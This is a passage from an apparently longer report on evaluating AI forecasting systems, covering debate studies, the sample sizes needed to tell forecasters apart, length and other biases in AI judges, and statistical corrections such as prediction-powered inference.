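Two studies with human judges partly support this. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) asked people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 to decide whether specific claims were true. The judges questioned two AI debaters in some sessions, and in others a single AI adviser that argued for a randomly assigned answer. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used lesser-known scientific and technological topics, and chose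 judges so that about half began with a false belief about the topic.

| Study | Method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

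In both studies, debate helped but a single adviser didn't. In the COVID-19 study, debate was also less likely to talk judges out of a correct answer. Among judges with mainstream views, this happened in 9% of debates and 23% of sessions with a single adviser. Judges' confidence was also more realistic after debate (a Brier score of 0.231) than after a single adviser (0.335). Still, 0.231 is only slightly better than the 0.25 that a judge would get by always saying 50%.

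The final accuracy in the newer study is also modest, at 57.6%. Both answers were equally likely to be right by design, so guessing would have scored 50%. The percentages imply that only about 92 people judged the individual debates, so 57.6% could easily be chance, although the improvement from 41.3% probably isn't (p = 0.028). The weighted vote did better, but it came from reanalysing judges' existing answers, and discussion among the judges added nothing.

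Debate was less dependable with AI judges. In the study by Carro and colleagues, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy also fell, from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be chance. An evaluator can't assume that debate will improve an AI judge without testing that judge.

All these questions had known answers, so one debater was right and could in principle show it. A forecast about 2040 has no known answer yet, and both debaters may be arguing honestly from incomplete evidence. The debaters in both studies were also copies of the same model, so they were likely to overlook the same things.

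The usual debate format, in which the judge picks a winner, also suits forecasts badly. If an event has a 30% chance, the side arguing that it won't happen has the better case. But a judge who is completely convinced and says 0% can expect a Brier score of 0.30, worse than the 0.21 for a judge who says 30%. It would make more sense for the debaters to argue over whether a stated probability is too high or too low. The judge would then hear the strongest considerations on each side, but would still need foresight to decide how much weight to give them.

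## How errors in judgement distort comparisons between systems

Someone choosing between two forecasting systems needs to know only which is better, not how accurate each one is. But the leading systems are now so close in accuracy that it takes a long time to tell them apart even when their forecasts are scored against real outcomes, and judges add further errors.

### How many outcomes a comparison takes

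Suppose every event in a test has a 45% chance of happening. One system always says 45%, the best possible forecast, and the other always says 55%. The second system's expected Brier score is worse by (0.55 − 0.45)² = 0.01. On any single question, however, it scores 0.1 better if the event happens and 0.1 worse if it doesn't, so luck matters far more than skill. A reader of Metaculus' *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World* calculated from these probabilities that the worse forecaster would be ahead 24% of the time after 51 questions and 8% of the time after 201.

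The number of questions a tester needs is about

n = (2.8 × s / d)²,

where d is the true gap in average scores and s is the standard deviation of the difference from question to question. The 2.8 combines two conventions: a 5% risk of finding a difference between equally good systems, and an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. In this example, d is 0.01 and s is about 0.1, so the tester needs about 784 questions. Detecting a gap half as large would take four times as many.

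The post, by Nikos Bosse, reports simulations of contests between a perfect forecaster, who always gives the true chance, and others whose probabilities contain random noise. The noisiest forecaster beat the perfect one in about 8% of 50-question contests. A forecaster with half as much noise, whose probabilities were off by an average of 6.5 percentage points, beat the perfect one in about 24%. That rate of upsets implies that d is about a tenth of s, as in the example above, so detecting this gap would also take nearly 800 questions. *AI Forecasting Evaluation*, a blog post that draws on the simulations, gives Brier scores of 0.167 for the perfect forecaster and 0.196 for the noisiest, and says that even this larger difference takes about 200 questions to detect with 80% probability.

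These figures assume that both forecasters answer the same questions. If they answered different ones, one might get easier questions, so detecting a gap of 0.01 would take about 9,800 questions per forecaster, assuming individual Brier scores had a standard deviation of 0.25. Testers lose much of the benefit of shared questions if they calculate a separate error bar for each system and check whether the bars overlap. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) recommends comparing systems question by question instead.

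Real comparisons can need even larger samples. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, calculated that it takes about 350 resolved questions to show that an AI system beats prediction-market prices if its Brier score is better by 0.02. It takes about 1,400 questions if the gap is 0.01, and about 15,500 if it is 0.003.

In its spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus found that professional forecasters led the team of top bots by 1.25 points over 99 questions. The 95% confidence interval ran from a professional lead of 4.87 points to a bot lead of 2.37. If scores varied as much as they did that spring, detecting a true gap of 1.25 points would take about 1,700 questions, and detecting the following season's gap of 0.26 points would take about 38,000. These statistical ties are good evidence that the gap is now small, but not that it is zero. The Forecasting Research Institute reports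 p-values from 0.14 to 0.41 for the systems it calls statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, so modest differences in either direction remain possible.

Related questions make comparisons between systems even less precise. If 784 questions come in groups of ten about the same event, and the differences in score between two systems have a correlation of 0.2 within each group, the questions provide only about as much information as 784 / (1 + 9 × 0.2) = 280 independent questions.

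Public leaderboards often rank one system above another without enough data to support the order. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) examines leaderboards for general language-model tests and finds that 11 of 40 pairwise rankings on one of them don't meet a standard of 5% significance and 80% power. On another, four of the nine pairs of adjacent systems in the top ten don't meet it either.

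Large samples are becoming easier to collect for short-range questions. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automatically generated and resolved 1,499 forecasting questions. If the questions were independent and s were again 0.1, a sample of that size would be enough to detect a gap of about 0.007.

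### When more votes help

In the example with forecasts of 45% and 55%, the better system gets the better score on 55% of questions, so each outcome works much like a vote that favours the better system 55% of the time. If judges prefer the better system 52% of the time, a tester needs about 4,900 independent votes to tell this from chance. At 51%, the tester needs about 19,600. But a judge who preferred the better system 70% of the time would be more informative than the outcomes, and about 50 such votes would be enough.

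It is hard to know which of these figures is realistic. In the ACE tournament, the correlation of 0.07 between ratings and accuracy implied that the better-rated of two forecasts was more accurate about 52% of the time. But luck limits any judge's score on this measure. In the example, a judge who always preferred the better system would agree with the outcomes only 55% of the time. A judge who preferred the better system 70% of the time would agree with the outcomes 0.7 × 0.55 + 0.3 × 0.45 = 52% of the time. Judges who barely seem to beat chance may therefore be fairly good at recognising the better system.

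Condorcet's theorem implies that adding votes makes a majority more likely to pick the better of two systems only if the judges are individually more likely than not to pick it. The table shows the chance that a majority vote picks the better system.

| Independent votes | If each vote has a 52% chance of being right | If each vote has a 48% chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | 66% | 34% |
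| 1,001 | 90% | 10% |
| 4,901 | 99.7% | 0.3% |

Judges might pick the better system only 48% of the time because they share a small bias, such as a preference for the worse system's writing style. With 101 votes, the tester would probably see a close result and remain unsure. With 4,901, the tester would have about an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant lead for the worse system. The error bar around a vote count covers only random error, so it shrinks as votes come in, even if the judges are biased.

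Judges' bias distorts a comparison between two systems only to the extent that it differs between them. If judges score every forecast one point too high, the better system still ranks first. The difference in bias can be large even for a judge who makes few mistakes.

For example, suppose a judge marks each system's answers to 100 yes-or-no questions by comparing them with the judge's own answers, 70 of which are right. System A gets those 70 questions right and 10 more, while system B gets them right and 20 more. A agrees with the judge on 90 questions: the 70 that both got right and the 20 that both got wrong. B agrees on only 80, because it made fewer of the judge's mistakes. The judge therefore scores A at 90% and B at 80%, although their true accuracy is 80% and 90%.

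*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that this reversal always happens on yes-or-no questions if every system is right wherever the judge is right. Real systems don't fit that pattern exactly, but when Llama-3 70B, which was right on 79% of a set of exam questions, marked ten leading models of the time, its ranking still differed greatly from the true one. The paper also shows that a judge who agrees with the truth 85% of the time is guaranteed to rank two systems correctly only if they are more than 30 percentage points apart. That is the worst case, but leading systems often differ by only a few points.

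Votes also don't record how much better one forecast is than another. In Metaculus' spring tournament, the professionals outscored the bots on 64% of questions, but the average scores were close because many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. A judge who knew every outcome and voted for the better forecast on each question would have given the professionals a clear victory.

Ratings can express the size of a difference, but according to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an early study of AI judges, separate ratings may miss subtle differences between two systems and may shift when the tester changes the judge model. The same study describes direct comparisons as probably steadier but unwieldy with many systems. Ten systems make 45 pairs, and a hundred make 4,950.

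### How a wordier system can come first

The ACE tournament gives a rough idea of how strong a shared bias can be. Among its human-written rationales, ratings had a correlation of 0.62 with length and 0.07 with the accuracy of the forecast, while length had a correlation of −0.03 with accuracy. A regression on length and accuracy estimates how much each contributes to the rating when the other stays the same. With everything in standard deviations, the weights are

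length: (0.62 + 0.07 × 0.03) / (1 − 0.03²) = 0.62

accuracy: (0.07 + 0.62 × 0.03) / (1 − 0.03²) = 0.09.

Ratings therefore rose about seven times as much with one standard deviation of extra length as with one standard deviation of extra accuracy. For scale, Karvetski and colleagues report that the rated rationales were 73 words (0.79 standard deviations) longer than those in the main sample.

If one system's rationales are one standard deviation longer than another's and its forecasts are one standard deviation less accurate, then by these weights its ratings would be 0.62 − 0.09 = 0.53 standard deviations higher. If ratings follow a bell curve, the less accurate system would get the higher rating in about 69% of comparisons, and about 55 comparisons would usually be enough to make its lead statistically significant.

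However, the ratio of seven to one exaggerates the judges' indifference to skill. Most of the variation in the accuracy of single forecasts is luck, which judges could not have rewarded because they didn't know the outcomes. The next table shows what the same correlations would imply if only part of the variation in accuracy came from real differences in forecast quality. Its last column gives the rating advantage of a system that is one standard deviation wordier and one standard deviation worse in real quality.

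| Share of variation in accuracy that isn't luck | Weight on length | Weight on real quality | Wordier system's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.62 | 0.09 | 0.53 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| 3% | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.18 |

Nobody knows the true share, and it makes a big difference. Even in the last row, where judges give real quality about three-quarters as much weight as length, the worse system comes first, as it does in every other row. The leading AI systems also differ much less in accuracy than two randomly chosen human forecasters do, while one system's rationales can easily be several times as long as another's.

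These correlations don't show that padding a rationale would raise its rating, since judges may have liked something else that long rationales tend to contain, such as facts. But when Karvetski and colleagues predicted ratings from length and 50 of their markers together, length had the largest weight, whereas it had a small negative weight when they predicted accuracy in the same way. The result may not fully apply to AI systems, because all the writers were people, and judges may have learned by now that length means very little in text from a language model.

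### Adjusting ratings and hiding the source

A tester can estimate how much length raises ratings and subtract that amount. In the ACE figures, this would increase the correlation between ratings and accuracy from 0.07 to 0.11, which still leaves ratings a weak guide. The adjustment could also unfairly lower the better system's ratings if that system writes more because it has done more useful research.

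Length is only one of the biases a tester would have to deal with. Dorner and colleagues cite evidence that AI judges prefer answers with lists, favour their own outputs and respond to the order in which they see two answers. They doubt that anyone could list and correct every such bias by hand, and a bias that nobody has thought of will still affect the ranking.

Hiding which system wrote each rationale stops judges from relying on reputation, and randomising the order keeps a preference for whichever comes first or last from consistently favouring one system. But the writing style can still influence judges. The ACE judges didn't see the writers' names and still favoured long rationales, and reviewers of research ideas overrated the AI-generated ones without knowing which they were. An AI judge may also favour text that resembles its own without recognising who wrote it.

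A stricter approach is to give every system the same template and word limit, which prevents large differences in length. This may cut useful detail, and systems can still differ in how confident or fluent they sound. If the ranking changes between reasonable formats, the tester can withhold it, as researchers did with unstable results when they tested AI judges on trading decisions.

### Combining judges with outcomes

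A tester can measure the overall size of a judge's bias without looking for its causes. Prediction-powered inference does this using the judge's scores on a large set of questions and real outcomes for a small random sample of them.

For example, suppose an AI judge estimates that system A's average Brier score on 1,000 questions is better than system B's by 0.020. The tester has outcomes for 100 of these questions. On those, the judge estimated that A led by 0.030, but the outcomes show that B led by 0.005, so the judge overstated A's lead by 0.035 on this sample. Subtracting 0.035 from 0.020 gives −0.015, so the corrected estimate is that B leads by 0.015.

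The 100 outcomes alone would have given B a lead of only 0.005. By the judge's estimates, those 100 questions suited A slightly better than the full set did, and the correction adjusts for this. The adjustment makes the estimate more precise if the judge is good at telling which questions suit which system, but otherwise it adds noise. With only 100 outcomes, the correction is very uncertain.

The corrected estimate is right on average however biased the judge is, provided the sample is random. To keep a poor judge from making it less precise, a refined version gives the judge's scores less weight when they don't track outcomes well. Dorner and colleagues explain that the benefit then depends on r, the correlation between the judge's scores and the true ones. Even with an unlimited supply of judge scores, the method is worth at most

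1 / (1 − r²)

times as many outcomes as the tester has. The table applies this limit to a comparison that would take 784 questions without a judge. To compare two systems, r should be the correlation between the judged and actual differences in their scores, which nobody seems to have measured for forecasts. The correlations from human tournaments are stand-ins.

| Source of the correlation | r | Greatest multiplication of the sample | Outcomes needed instead of 784 |
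|---|---|---|---|
| Human ratings and single forecasts in ACE | 0.07 | 1.005 | 780 |
| Explanation Quality Markers and single forecasts in ACE | 0.23 | 1.06 | 743 |
| Forecasters' accuracy in one season and the next | 0.70 | 1.96 | 400 |

Ratings like those in ACE would reduce the number of questions the tester needs from 784 to 780. Halving the number would require a correlation of about 0.7. The last row reaches that level only because it concerns season averages, and no judge or method in the ACE data came close to it on single questions.

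The main result of Dorner and colleagues concerns answers that are either right or wrong. If the judge's marks are correct no more often than the system's answers, r² can't exceed one half, so using the judge reduces the number of outcomes or other true labels needed by at most half.

When a judge makes at least as many mistakes as the system being assessed, many of the answers the judge marks wrong may be right. Suppose a system is right 90% of the time, and a judge catches all its errors but also marks 10% of all answers wrong when they are right. The judge is 90% accurate, yet half the answers marked wrong are right. The squared correlation (r²) between the judge's verdicts and the truth is 0.44, so adding those verdicts to a sample of verified answers can increase the sample's effective size by a factor of at most 1.8.

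In experiments with AI judges on exam questions and chatbot answers, Dorner and colleagues found that the possible gain was often well below two, and clearly exceeded two only when leading models of the time judged a much weaker one. They note that the same limit applies to human judges, such as crowdworkers, if the judges' majority verdict is less accurate than the system.

The limit doesn't transfer exactly to forecasting, because a Brier score is not simply right or wrong. But AI forecasters now predict better than most judges, which is the situation Dorner and colleagues had in mind. They note that a judge can do better if judging is substantially easier than the task, or if there is enough data to train a specialised evaluator. The markers are a step in that direction, but would still reduce the number of questions needed by only about 5%.

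A newer method tries to get more out of a few labels by making assumptions about the judge. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate how often a system fails by modelling two properties of an AI judge: how often it flags real failures, and how often it flags good answers by mistake. If it flags 80% of real failures and 10% of good answers, and flags 25% of all answers, the true failure rate must be

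(0.25 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 21%.

The estimated failure rate depends heavily on the judge's error rates. If the judge flags 20% of good answers, the failure rate is only 8%. A tester with few labels can estimate these error rates only roughly, so Shen and colleagues use the labels to set a plausible range for each one and keep its final estimate within that range. This introduces a small bias but reduces random error.

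In tests on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers, the method lowered the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with similar methods. A version that let the judge's reliability vary with its confidence lowered the error by up to about 30%, with the largest gains when labels were scarce. If the ranges are wrong, more judge scores don't remove the resulting bias. The method handles only yes-or-no labels, so a tester could use it to estimate how often a system's forecasts beat the crowd's, but not by how much.

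### Which questions have outcomes

All these corrections require outcomes for a representative sample of the questions the tester cares about. Prediction-powered inference, for example, assumes that the judge's average bias is the same in the random sample as in the full set. If the full set includes questions about 2040, the tester cannot get such a sample, because those outcomes are not yet known. The resolved questions will mostly be about the next few months, and a judge who is fair about next month's elections may still be biased towards dramatic forecasts about the distant future.

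If too many of the resolved questions are on one subject, the tester can give those questions less weight, but no weighting can make up for having no long-range outcomes.

Waiting for the first long-range questions to resolve can make the problem worse. For example, a test might have 100 questions about whether various events will happen by 2040, with each event having a 30% chance. If that chance is spread evenly over the 14 years, six or seven of the events will have happened after three years. Those questions resolve "yes", and the rest stay open because none can resolve "no" until the deadline. One forecaster gave every event 30%, and another gave every event 60%. On the resolved questions, the first has a Brier score of 0.49 and the second 0.16, so the second looks much better. Over all 100 questions, the first is better, with an expected score of 0.21 against 0.30. A tester who used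 the early outcomes to correct a judge would make the judge's scores favour the wrong forecaster.

The tester can avoid this by fixing a date in advance and scoring all the questions due by then. Partial results also help for some quantities. *AI Forecasting Evaluation* gives the example of a forecast, made on 1 September, of 15,000 flu cases by the end of the year. If there have already been 10,000 by 1 October, the forecast is almost certainly too low. But only a small fraction of questions have such useful milestones, according to the post, and someone usually has to define them one by one.

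If the 2030 infection rate were used as a milestone for the forecast that US respiratory infections will halve by 2040, little change would hardly help a tester choose between a forecaster who said 7% and one who said 20%. Both would expect little change by then, because the project's own roadmap has no commercial products by 2030.
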